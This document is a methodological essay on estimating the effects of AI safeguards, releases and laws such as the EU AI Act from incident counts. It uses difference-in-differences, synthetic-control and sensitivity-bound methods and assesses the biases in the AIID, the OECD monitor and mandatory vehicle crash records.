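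Spillover occurs when an intervention on one product changes the incident count for another. Rivals might copy a safeguard, which would reduce the comparison product's incidents and make the intervention look less effective than it was. People who want to misuse a chatbot might also move to one that still allows it, which would increase the comparison product's incidents and make the intervention look more effective than it was.

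In the first example in this section, A went from 40 to 54 incidents a month and B from 30 to 50. Suppose A's safeguard always prevents 6 incidents on A, but B's later count varies:

| What happens at B | B after | Estimated effect on A | True change across both products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 50 | −6 | −6 |
| B copies the safeguard and prevents 5 | 45 | −1 | −11 |
| 4 of A's 6 incidents move to B | 54 | −10 | −2 |

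If a safeguard also reduces incidents in the comparison series, its effect will be underestimated. Brodersen and colleagues give an example from advertising, where an American campaign that also reaches Canada will seem less effective if Canada is the comparison. The effect will be overestimated if the safeguard moves incidents into the comparison series, as would have happened in the British seat-belt comparison if car passengers had moved to the back seat to avoid wearing a belt.

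Choosing a comparison series to avoid spillover can make parallel trends less plausible. Two general-purpose chatbots share users, capabilities and press coverage, which makes their incident trends similar, but developers can easily copy a safeguard from one to the other and users can easily switch between them. A warehouse robot would avoid both kinds of spillover, but it has little in common with a chatbot, so its incident counts are less likely to follow the same trend.

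Analysts can check the combined incident count for all the products that users might switch between. This count includes displaced misuse, but it needs its own comparison series. Analysts can also estimate direct and spillover effects together, as *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025) does for the arrival of new industries in Puerto Rico. This approach requires them to specify in advance which products an intervention could affect.

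### False dates and untouched outcomes

An analyst can test a method by applying it where the true effect should be zero. If a safeguard began in month 25, for example, the analyst can take only the first 24 months, pretend that the safeguard began in month 13, and repeat the calculation. If the estimated effect at this placebo date is −5, an estimate of −6 for the real date is not convincing. Repeating the test for several placebo dates shows how often ordinary movements in the gap look significant. If they do so in much more than 5% of tests, either the standard errors are too small or the trends are not parallel.

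Economists often show the same information in an event-study plot, with a separate estimate for each month before and after the intervention. Roth (2024) notes that readers find these plots more convincing when they show a jump or bend near the intervention date, because a steady difference in trends cannot explain it.

Forecasting methods need a different test. The analyst can hide the last six months before the safeguard, fit the model to the earlier data and forecast the hidden months. If these forecasts are typically wrong by 8 incidents, a difference of 6 between the forecast and the actual count after the safeguard is not unusual. A close fit to the months used for estimation is much weaker evidence that the model forecasts well, because the analyst chose the weights to produce that fit.

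Another check uses a negative-control outcome, which the safety measure could not affect but the suspected confounder could. For a safeguard meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, one candidate is the number of recorded cases in which the same chatbot invented legal citations. A drop in both self-harm cases and invented citations would suggest that people were using the chatbot less or that reporters were losing interest in it.

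The negative control can also correct the estimate. If self-harm incidents fall by 30% and invented citations by 20%, dividing 0.70 by 0.80 gives 0.875, which implies that the safeguard prevented 12.5% of self-harm incidents. This assumes that the confounder affects both kinds of incident by the same percentage. Reporters might tire of invented citations sooner than of deaths, which would make the correction too large. Roth and colleagues describe a more general method that adjusts for a variable affected by the same confounders but not by the intervention.

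### Several plausible trends

The last check is to repeat the analysis under every trend the analyst considered reasonable before seeing the results. In the earlier example, incidents rose from 40 to 54 for chatbot A and from 30 to 50 for chatbot B. Suppose that incidents rose by 16 for a third chatbot, C, and that in the previous interval of the same length, A's count had risen by 3 less than B's.

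| Assumption about A without the safeguard | Counterfactual | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same rise as B in incidents | 60 | −6 |
| Same rise as B in percentage terms | 66.7 | −12.7 |
| 3 incidents less than B's rise, as before | 57 | −3 |
| Same rise as C in incidents | 56 | −2 |

Every estimate is a reduction, but the largest is more than six times the smallest. A researcher could claim with some confidence that the safeguard helped, at least before allowing for noise, but could not say how many incidents it prevented.

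The third row extends the earlier difference between the trends along a straight line. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) develops such estimates for measures adopted at different times. The estimates are correct if the difference follows a straight line, and the paper recommends wider bounds when the earlier data do not fit one well.

An analyst can combine the first and last rows if there is reason to think that A's rise would have been between those of B and C. For instance, B might depend more than A on a fast-growing group of teenage users, and C less. The effect is then between −6 and −2, without assuming that A was parallel to either. Roth and colleagues call this bracketing.

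### What a passed pre-trend test does not show

Before reporting a difference-in-differences estimate, researchers usually test whether the series moved in parallel before the intervention. They often take the lack of a significant difference as support for the parallel trends assumption. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, found that the test often misses a difference large enough to matter, and that relying on it can make the remaining bias worse.

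Suppose a safeguard has no effect, but A gains 5.9 more incidents than B every quarter. Changes in the gap between them have a standard error of 3. The test for a difference in the quarter before the safeguard will detect this trend only half the time, because 5.9 is almost exactly the significance threshold of 1.96 × 3. The estimate for the quarter after the safeguard has the same expected size and standard error, so it will also be significant half the time, which is ten times the intended false positive rate of 5%.

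Records that pass the test tend to be ones in which noise hid the trend, for instance because the gap was unusually small in the last quarter before the safeguard. A small gap then reduces the apparent rise before the safeguard but increases the rise afterwards, because both are measured from that quarter. In the example, the average false effect is 5.9 across all records but about 7.1 among those that pass. Roth proves that the bias is always worse among records that pass when the difference between the trends keeps moving in one direction and the noise is equally large in every period.

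To see how much this matters in practice, he searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with an event-study plot, 12 of which had the data and estimates he needed. For each of these, he simulated records with the same number of periods and the same noise, and added a straight-line difference in trends that the usual test would detect half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the effect the paper reported, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 24% of the time. Among simulated records that passed the test, the bias in the first period after the intervention was up to about twice the average over all records.

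Even perfectly parallel past trends would not guarantee parallel trends later. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang, in which boys' and girls' average heights rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Boys have bar mitzvahs at 13, but these do not cause the divergence. Similarly, two chatbots might have matching incident counts for years until one adds a voice mode in the same release as a new safeguard, and the voice mode could then cause a difference that is attributed to the safeguard.

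A longer record can help because it gives a difference in trends more time to appear, according to Development Impact, a World Bank blog. Roth adds that whether it helps depends on what causes the difference. Parallel trends before 2019 would be of little use in a study of COVID-19 cases, and the same is true of trends in chatbot incidents from before most people used chatbots.

Some researchers reverse the test. They start from the hypothesis that the earlier difference was large and reject it only if the data clearly show that it was small. A short, noisy record will then usually fail the test, rather than pass because it contains too little information. But a small earlier difference does not guarantee a valid confidence interval for the effect.

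### Bounds on departures from parallel trends

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replaced the choice between accepting and rejecting the assumption with a calculation of how far it could fail before the conclusion changed. They split every estimate into two parts:

estimate = effect of the intervention + difference in trends

An intervention has no effect before it happens, so apart from noise, any earlier change in the gap between the series is a difference in trends. The parallel trends assumption implies that this difference is zero after the intervention, but Rambachan and Roth allow it to be up to M̄ times the largest difference seen before the intervention. An M̄ of 0 means exactly parallel trends, and an M̄ of 1 allows a difference as large as the largest earlier one.

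Suppose chatbot A recorded 10, 12, 11 and 11 more incidents than chatbot B in the four quarters before A's safeguard, and 5 more in the quarter after. The gap fell from 11 to 5, so the difference-in-differences estimate is −6. The gap's largest earlier change from one quarter to the next was 2. Suppose also that noise adds a margin of 3 incidents on either side of the estimate.

| M̄ | Departure allowed | Possible effect, ignoring noise | Possible effect, with noise |
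|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −9 to −3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −7 to −5 | −10 to −2 |
| 1 | 2 | −8 to −4 | −11 to −1 |
| 2 | 4 | −10 to −2 | −13 to +1 |
| 3 | 6 | −12 to 0 | −15 to +3 |

The conclusion that the safeguard reduced incidents still holds if the departure is as large as the worst in the previous year, but not if it is twice as large. The interval reaches zero at an M̄ of 1.5, which researchers call the breakdown value. The last column is simplified. The full method also allows for noise in measuring the earlier movements, so it tends to give wider intervals when the early data are poor.

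Published results can be more fragile than this one. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) applies the method to activity on Reddit. The estimated effect on the number of comments a day stops being significant once M̄ exceeds 0.30, which means once the allowed departure is about a third as large as the worst earlier one. For the number of people commenting, the threshold is 0.50.

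When the trends were already diverging steadily, a second kind of bound works better. Suppose the gap between the two series was 10, 12, 14 and 16 incidents in the four quarters before the safeguard and 14 in the quarter after it. Assuming parallel trends gives an effect of −2, but extending the earlier trend gives an expected gap of 18 and an effect of −4. Rambachan and Roth let the slope change by up to M incidents per quarter. If M is 1, the expected gap is between 17 and 19 and the effect is between −5 and −3. If M is 4, the expected gap could be as low as 14, so the safeguard may have had no effect.

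The data cannot determine the right value of M or M̄. The breakdown value also depends on how the earlier departures are summarized. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) proposes a method that can use the average earlier departure instead of the largest. In the first example, the three earlier movements were 2, 1 and 0 in size, so using their average of 1 would double the breakdown value from 1.5 to 3 with the same data. Reporting the departure in incidents as well is clearer, because it is 3 in both cases.

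A stable record before the intervention makes the bounds narrow, but it may be a poor guide to a period when a new model suddenly increases use. An analyst who expects such a jump should set the limit based on its likely size. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) similarly limits how quickly a product and the weighted average built to match it can diverge. If chatbot A could outgrow its synthetic comparison by 1 incident a month, the possible bias would reach 6 incidents after six months, as large as the safeguard's estimated effect.

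## Whether AI incident databases meet the assumptions

All the methods so far take incident counts as given. They can separate the effect of a safety measure from the effect of growth in AI use only if changes in the count come from changes in the incidents, not in how they were recorded. A data source therefore needs a constant definition of an incident, a constant chance of recording each one, correct dates, known exposure, and enough independent events.

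No source of AI incident data meets all five conditions. Mandatory vehicle records come closest:

| Source | Constant definition | Constant chance of recording | Correct dates | Known exposure | Enough independent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | No | No | Often, for single events | No | Only for common harms |
| OECD monitor (AIM) | Not across its 2024 change of method | No | Weak, because late articles can become new entries | No | Many entries, but many duplicates |
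| California collision reports | Yes, for vehicle tests | Nearly | Yes | Yes, miles driven | Yes, statewide |
| Federal crash reports | Mostly | Nearly | Yes | Only by estimate | Yes |

### A constant definition

The AIID's definition leaves its editors a lot of discretion. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the database does not strictly define harm and accepts any case with a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) reports that the editors have spent years developing their guidelines in response to new technologies and new kinds of harm. Updating the guidelines is sensible for an archive, but an event that editors would have rejected in 2020 might count in 2025.

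People also apply the same definition differently. Mengesha and colleagues asked small groups to judge whether AIID entries matched a written description of a harm. Average agreement between pairs of people, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.56 for vehicle injuries and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Deciding whether an event belongs in the database takes similar judgment, so a change of editor could change the count.

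The categories are also loose. The 75 "autonomous vehicle" incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AIID include one involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another involving allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance system. Neither is a robotaxi collision, and no rule about robotaxis would have prevented them.

Incident counts also depend on how editors group harms. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. An editor could enter it as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Such choices can hide large differences in the number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues found 13 AIID entries on deepfake investment scams for 2024 and 21 for 2025. Using a language model, they estimated that the entries described between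 13 and 1,101 victims in 2024 and between 23 and 970,166 in 2025. The number of entries rose by about 60%, but the number of victims could have fallen or grown more than a thousandfold.

A fixed grouping rule would barely distort a trend, but grouping probably becomes more common as a harm becomes routine, because journalists stop covering single cases and write about the pattern instead. Paeth and colleagues note that news editors sometimes merge incidents into larger narratives and leave out the details needed for separate entries. The count could then level off while the harm keeps growing, and a safeguard introduced at that point would appear to have worked.

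AIM tends to split one incident into several entries. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a later article about the same event can become a new entry. A death, the lawsuit that follows and the settlement could count as three incidents.

Mandatory reporting rules leave less room for judgment. Companies must report a crash to the federal regulator if it had a listed consequence, such as an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a hospitalisation, and an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Analysts still need to remove duplicates, because several companies can report the same crash and a company can file again when it learns more.

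### A constant chance of being recorded

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages a harm must pass through to reach a public database: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and the database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If 70% of harms passed each stage, about 12% would reach the database. Raising the rate at every stage to 75% would bring the total to about 18%, increasing the incident count by about half.

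At the AIID, the last two stages depend on very few people. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The top submitters were current or former editors. The count can change if one of them takes a new job or sets up a better news alert.

Changes in data collection have probably already distorted incident counts. The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. The paper is a student project published on the database's own blog and was not peer reviewed. If its explanation is right, a simple before-and-after comparison would tend to make a measure adopted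 at the start of 2022 appear to reduce incidents and one adopted at the start of 2023 appear to increase them.

Press attention is harder to measure. Abraham and colleagues used Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy in a model of monthly deepfake incidents. A rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on a scale from 0 to 100, was associated with 88% more recorded incidents. The p-value was 0.121, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many, so attention may have a large effect on the count or none.

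Incidents also cause some of the searches. Abraham and colleagues cite the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024 as the kind of case that can multiply worldwide attention. Adjusting for searches removes some of the extra reporting but can also remove part of a real increase in harm.

Even if the chance of recording each kind of harm stays constant, the share of all harms recorded can change with the mix. Suppose a database records half of all harmful robotaxi crashes and 1% of harmful deepfakes. With 100 crashes and 1,000 deepfakes, it records 60 of 1,100 harms, or 5.5%. If the number of deepfakes doubles, it records 70 of 2,100, or 3.3%. The recorded count rises by only 17% when the actual number of harms rises by 91%.

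The topics of AIID reports have changed a great deal. Chen and colleagues found that reports from 2015 and 2016 were mostly about racist and sexist search results, robots and self-driving cars. The focus had moved by 2019 to algorithms with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 to chatbots and other generative AI. Reports about robots fell sharply after 2018 while reports about self-driving cars kept growing, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a shift in journalists' interest.

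### The AIID compared with California's mandatory records

California's mandatory collision reports offer a rare check on press-based counts, because companies face penalties for not filing them and the press does not influence their contents. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's vehicle incidents month by month. They describe the overlap as 85 months, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.

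The AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123. Abraham and colleagues then shifted one series by up to six months in either direction to allow for delays in press coverage. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and no shift gave a significant result. A correlation of 0.199 means that one series accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

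Small counts explain part of the weak correlation. Suppose California averaged 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID recorded each one with a constant 8% chance. The correlation would be about 0.42, because a month could have no entries or two just by chance. The observed correlation of 0.123 is well below that, and it might have been lower still without a shared trend from the growing number of test vehicles.

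The two sources also cover different events. The AIID includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, neither of which belong in the state's autonomous-vehicle records. This difference explains part of the mismatch, and the sources might agree more closely if the comparison were limited to the same places and vehicles. But anyone who uses the AIID's vehicle category unfiltered has the same mismatch.

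Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on the level and recent direction of the incident count. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which is almost no agreement beyond chance (κ = 0.062). The sorting rule made agreement less likely because it put months without incidents in their own phase. The AIID data had 46 such months and the California data had none. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about a third of the time.

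The most relevant comparison for judging safety measures is whether both sources show the same sudden changes. An algorithm that looks for shifts in the average level found five in California's reports and three in the AIID, but only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 appeared only in California's reports. Abraham and colleagues link them to changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise's robotaxis. A shift in October 2022 appeared only in the AIID. An analyst using only the AIID could therefore miss a real change in collisions or find one that did not happen.

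### Correct dates and reporting delay

Some incidents have no clear date. In the Dutch benefits scandal, Paeth and colleagues could not say precisely when officials introduced the faulty parts of the system, and the harm to families continued long after the accusations. Disinformation campaigns can also run for months or years. A database has to give each incident a single date, and an analyst may then treat all of the harm as if it occurred in that month.

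Other dates are wrong or unusable. Before measuring delays, Abraham and colleagues discarded records in which the report came before the incident or more than five years after it. These records typically made up 8% to 13% of the data.

Among the rest, vehicle reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. For deepfakes since 2021, the average was 17 days and the median 1 day, so at least half appeared within a day and a few took much longer. Before 2019, delays of several years were common because people were finding old cases. These figures exclude any time a report waits before an editor adds it to the database, so the full delay can be longer.

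Reporting delay makes recent months look safer than they were. Suppose 20 incidents happen every month, and a database has 40% of them after one month, 70% after two, 90% after three and all of them after four. A safeguard with no effect begins at the start of April, and an analyst downloads the data at the end of June:

| Month | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
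| Incidents that happened | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share recorded by the end of June | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Incidents recorded | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 |

The average falls from 20 before the safeguard to 13.3 after it, an apparent reduction of 33%. The decline steepens each month, as it would if users were gradually adopting the safeguard. A later download of the data would show no decline.

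Nowcasting corrects recent counts by estimating how many incidents have yet to appear. In the simplest version, the analyst divides each count by the share of incidents that the database usually has by that stage. Here, 18/0.9, 14/0.7 and 8/0.4 all give 20. The correction removes the bias if the usual share is right, but it magnifies noise. Each extra incident recorded for June adds 2.5 to the estimate, and Poisson variation gives that estimate a standard deviation of about 7, compared with 4.5 for a complete month.

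For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues corrected the counts for the last four months, because the AIID usually has 97.7% of incidents after that long. They multiplied the latest month's count by up to five. A factor that large does not fit well with a median delay of one day, which implies that roughly half or more of a month's incidents appear before the month ends. The right factor would then be about two, and using five would more than double the latest estimate. Correcting too little can make an intervention look successful when it wasn't, but correcting too much can hide a real success.

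Nowcasting also assumes that reporting delays stay constant, but a safety law might shorten them. Suppose a new reporting duty raises the share of incidents recorded within a month from 40% to 80%. If 20 incidents happen, the database has 16 of them after a month. Dividing 16 by the old 40% gives an estimate of 40 incidents, twice the true number. Abraham and colleagues list models with changing delays as future work.

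An analyst can avoid the correction by leaving out the latest months. Mengesha and colleagues' software excludes the three months before the search when it compares recent periods. Excluding these months is safer, but it removes much of the evidence about a recent measure.

### Incident dates and report dates

The choice of date can also reverse a long-term trend. When Abraham and colleagues dated the AIID's vehicle cases by incident, the monthly rate rose by 44% roughly every 37 months (95% interval 11% to 87%). They say the trend declined when they dated the same cases by report. They give no figure there, but elsewhere they mention a vehicle trend with a rate ratio of 0.357, a fall of 64%, which probably comes from the report-dated series.

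Delay alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The report-dated series seems to have counted articles instead of incidents. Its variance was apparently at least 12 times its mean, compared with 1.2 times for the incident-dated series, and such a high ratio is typical when a single crash produces dozens of articles. According to Richards and colleagues, each AIID incident has between 1 and 58 reports.

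This can reverse the trend. Suppose 3 crashes one year receive 30 articles each, and 6 crashes several years later receive 5 each. The number of crashes doubles, but the number of articles falls from 90 to 30. A safety measure adopted between the two periods would seem to have failed if researchers counted crashes, but to have succeeded if they counted articles. Early crashes, such as the fatal ones involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test vehicle in 2018, were new and received heavy coverage.

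The incident date is the right one for judging a safety measure because the measure can only affect incidents that happen after it begins. Report dates are easier to obtain and don't leave gaps in recent months, but they mix old incidents with new ones. If half of the reports in the month after a law takes effect concern earlier incidents, a law that prevents 40% of new incidents will appear to prevent only 20%.

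### Known exposure

Abraham and colleagues used California's monthly mileage from December 2020 to November 2024, a total of 23.4 million miles. The AIID had 39 vehicle incidents in those four years, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was almost flat, with a slope of −0.007 incidents a month. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

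Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects growing deployment rather than growing danger. The estimates are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it. The p-value implies a 95% interval for the slope from about −0.065 to +0.019. At the upper end, the rate would rise by about 0.9 incidents per million miles over four years, which is more than half of the average rate.

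They also describe the raw count as flat over the full period from 2014 to 2025 (slope +0.006 a month, p = 0.775). That p-value is hard to reconcile with their other results. A slope of 0.006 would raise the monthly count by about 0.8 incidents over 128 months, which is more than the series' average of about 0.6. The slope is also close to the growth that was significant in their count model (p = 0.007).

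The rate has another weakness because the miles come only from California while the incidents come from several places. A company that expands to another state can add incidents to the calculation without adding miles, which would raise the rate even if every vehicle was as safe as before.

Federal reports have the opposite problem: they cover crashes well but need an outside estimate of mileage. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that automated vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. To get the 2025 mileage, they scaled up figures from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose share of the industry's miles might have been 49% or 68%. A 49% share gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4, a drop of more than 50%, while a 68% share gives about 7.5, a drop of 20%.

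No one publishes a comparable figure for deepfakes. As a proxy, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that users gave eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where developers share code. A star works like a bookmark. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months, since old programs fall out of use. The proxy does not measure how many deepfakes people make, and it leaves out anyone who uses a commercial app.

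The proxy strongly affects the results. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the data. After adjustment, the risk was only 0.05 standard deviations above the historical average. The adjusted level was almost the same from 2017 to mid-2020, when the AIID recorded 0.2 incidents a month. Abraham and colleagues attribute the recent adjusted figure to the growth in stars, and leave open whether risk returned to normal or the proxy grew faster than the incidents.

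The stars proxy runs from 10 to 100, so it can explain at most a tenfold increase, but incidents rose about 66-fold. The rest of the adjustment must come from the model's other terms, search interest and a curved time trend. The adjusted risk measures how far incidents depart from that fitted curve, so it can stay near average while incidents grow. A flexible trend like this can also absorb the effect of a safety measure.

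The estimated start of the lasting rise in deepfake risk depends on the half-life of a star. In a check, the rise began in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and in September 2021 with a half-life of 24 months. The main analysis put it in March 2022. All of these results support the claim that risk rose and stayed high, but an analyst could not use them to judge a platform rule from December 2021, because the rule comes before the rise in some versions and after it in another.

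Many harms lack even a usable proxy for exposure. Mengesha and colleagues tried to compare harm with exposure for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams, but classified none of the three. For facial recognition, the latest survey of American cities was from 2020, and their projections of the share of jurisdictions using it in 2025 ranged from 25% to 56%.

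### Enough independent events

A 30% reduction in incidents would be a substantial achievement for a safeguard, but detecting it takes a lot of data. An analyst comparing two periods of equal length, with independent incidents and no trend, would need about 150 incidents in the earlier period and about 105 in the later one to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

| Series | Incidents a month | Months needed before the measure, and again after it |
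|---|---|---|
| AIID vehicles, December 2020 to November 2024 | 0.8 | 185 |
| AIID deepfakes, March 2022 to September 2025 | 6.5 | 23 |
| AIID deepfakes, February to September 2025 | 13.2 | 11 |
| Federal vehicle crashes, 2024 | 45 | 3 |

These are minimum figures, and adding a straight-line trend term would roughly quadruple them. Reaching the larger figures with AIID vehicle data would take more than a century. From July 2014 to February 2025, 57% of months had no vehicle incidents, which is also why Abraham and colleagues could not properly fit one of their statistical models.

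Duplicate entries make incident counts look more precise than they are. In AIM, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. If the 77 entries were independent events, the relative standard error of the 2025 count would be 11%, but with 3 events it is 58%.

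Separate events are not independent if they share a cause, such as one faulty update. According to Paeth and colleagues, the AIID has proposed listing such cases as "variants" of a known incident. Grouping variants makes the events more independent but leaves fewer to count.

### Short windows and single categories

Incident databases could still be useful if their faults stay constant over the period studied. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when analysts compare two periods using the same method. If a database records 5% of harms in both years, a rise from 10 entries to 17 correctly shows a 70% increase, even though 95% of harms are missing. The argument holds only if the chance of a harm being recorded stays the same.

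Their own estimates for chatbots and self-harm allow a rough test. From 2024 to 2025, harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7, but the number of AIID entries per harmful conversation grew by a factor of 3.6. In AIM, matching entries grew by a factor of 9.6, or nearly 6 per harmful conversation. The test covers one category over two consecutive years, which is close to the best case for the argument.

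Counting only individual people gives a less clear result. The AIID goes from 2 cases to 6, and AIM from 1 to 3. If the chance of recording had stayed constant while harm rose by a factor of 1.7, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of the AIID's 8 cases being split at least this unevenly. The cleaner data are therefore compatible with stable recording, but there are too few cases to confirm it. The test also compares deaths and injuries with an estimate of harmful conversations, and the two may not have grown at the same rate.

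The California comparison shows that limiting the analysis to another single category, vehicles, does not produce a reliable monthly series. Abraham and colleagues propose using human experts to interpret the reports. From AIID entries, they identified Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, the growth of Cruise's service by June 2022 and its departure after October 2023. This is good evidence about when companies started and stopped operating. But their interpretation assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so incidents depend mainly on miles driven. An analyst testing a safety measure can't assume that danger per mile is roughly constant, because the test is meant to find out whether the measure changed it.

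A shorter window leaves less time for editors, rules and AI use to change. Deepfake incidents since 2021 suit a short window best because reports usually appear within days. But at 13.2 incidents a month, comparing the three months before an intervention with the three months after would reliably detect only a reduction of about 55% or more. Press attention can also change within weeks. If we take the estimated link between searches and recorded deepfakes at face value, a 14-point drop in search interest would reduce recorded deepfakes by 30% without any change in harm.

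A comparison series from the same database would correct for an editor's absence, but not for a shift in attention from one harm to another. Reports about robots and self-driving cars both grew until 2018 and then moved in opposite directions. An analyst who had used one to predict the other would have mistaken a change in journalists' interests for a change in safety.

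## Whether release and intervention dates meet the assumptions

Even with a good incident count, an interrupted time series requires a known start date for the intervention and no other change at that date that could affect the count. The timing must also be unrelated to recent incidents, and there must be enough months of data before and after that date to separate an effect from noise. Britain's seat-belt law met most of these conditions, but AI releases, safeguards and laws usually fail at least one.

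### Seven weeks between leading models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed 17 times between then and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4, at just over three months.

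At that pace, a comparison of one year with the next spans about 15 changes of leader. The two years provide only 24 monthly counts, which are too few for a regression to estimate a separate step for each change as well as a trend and the effect of a safeguard.

Changes of leader also undercount releases, because many new models never take the lead. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists nine models and one AI agent framework released during the five months its data cover, from October 2025 to March 2026. Four of the models came out in February.

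Frequent releases make it hard to find an intervention date with no other plausible cause of a change in incidents nearby. They don't prove that any particular comparison is wrong, because a new leader on the index does not necessarily change the number of incidents. The index measures capability, and a model that tops it may have few users for months.

### Staged access and silent updates

A model can affect incident counts before its public release. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in the company's Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix bugs, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

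An analyst could date this model from the partners' first access, the April announcement or the public release. Choosing the public release puts the partners' use in the "before" period, which raises the baseline and makes any later increase look smaller. A rise in the count is also ambiguous, because organisations that find and fix more bugs disclose more of them while their software gets safer.

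Developers can change a model without changing its name, for instance by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or tightening the filter on its replies. They do not always announce these updates, and they may release them to a few users first. Suppose a filter prevents 40% of incidents among the users it covers, and it reaches a quarter of users in the first month, half in the second, three-quarters in the third and everyone in the fourth. It then prevents an average of 25% of incidents over the four months. A regression that assumes the filter reached everyone in the first month will underestimate its full effect.

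Incident records may not identify the version either. Shaffer Shane and colleagues match posts by product names such as "Claude" and "Gemini" to find duplicate reports, but each name covers many models. Their classifier also labels the model shown in a post, but one possible label is "Unknown". Even if a developer publishes the exact date of an update, an outside analyst may not be able to tell which later incidents involved the updated model.

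### Safeguards that arrive with a more capable model

Developers often add safeguards in the same release as new abilities, sometimes because the abilities require them. Suppose a new model attracts 40% more use and is 20% more dangerous per conversation because it can now edit users' files. It also comes with a filter that prevents 40% of the harm. The incident count changes by a factor of

1.4 × 1.2 × 0.6 ≈ 1.01

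The count barely moves, even though the filter works well. A regression cannot separate the filter's effect from the model's, because the variable for each is 0 before the release and 1 after it. Adjusting for accurate data on use would remove the factor of 1.4 and leave 0.72, which still combines the model's extra danger with the filter's benefit. A model with no extra danger and a filter that prevents 28% of the harm would also give 0.72.

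A regulator deciding whether to allow the release might only want to know if users are safer per conversation than before, and the combined effect of 0.72 is enough for that. But a developer deciding whether to keep the filter needs to know its separate effect. The developer could estimate this by adding the filter to an older model on a different date, or by giving it to a random half of users first.

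### The EU AI Act's many start dates

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties start later. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added new bans, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). With those amendments, the main dates are:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
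| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force, with no duties for companies yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models, and fines for breaking the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
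| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

An analyst who treats August 2024 as the law's start date will underestimate its effect. Suppose the bans prevented 20% of incidents from February 2025 onwards and the count had no trend. The bans applied in only six of the 12 months after August 2024, so a comparison with the previous year would show a 10% reduction.

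Even if a study uses the right date for each duty, its estimate of the effect may be too small, because companies know the dates years ahead and may comply early. This is called anticipation. A deadline can also delay compliance. Models already on the market before August 2025 got two extra years to comply, which gave developers a reason to release models before that date.

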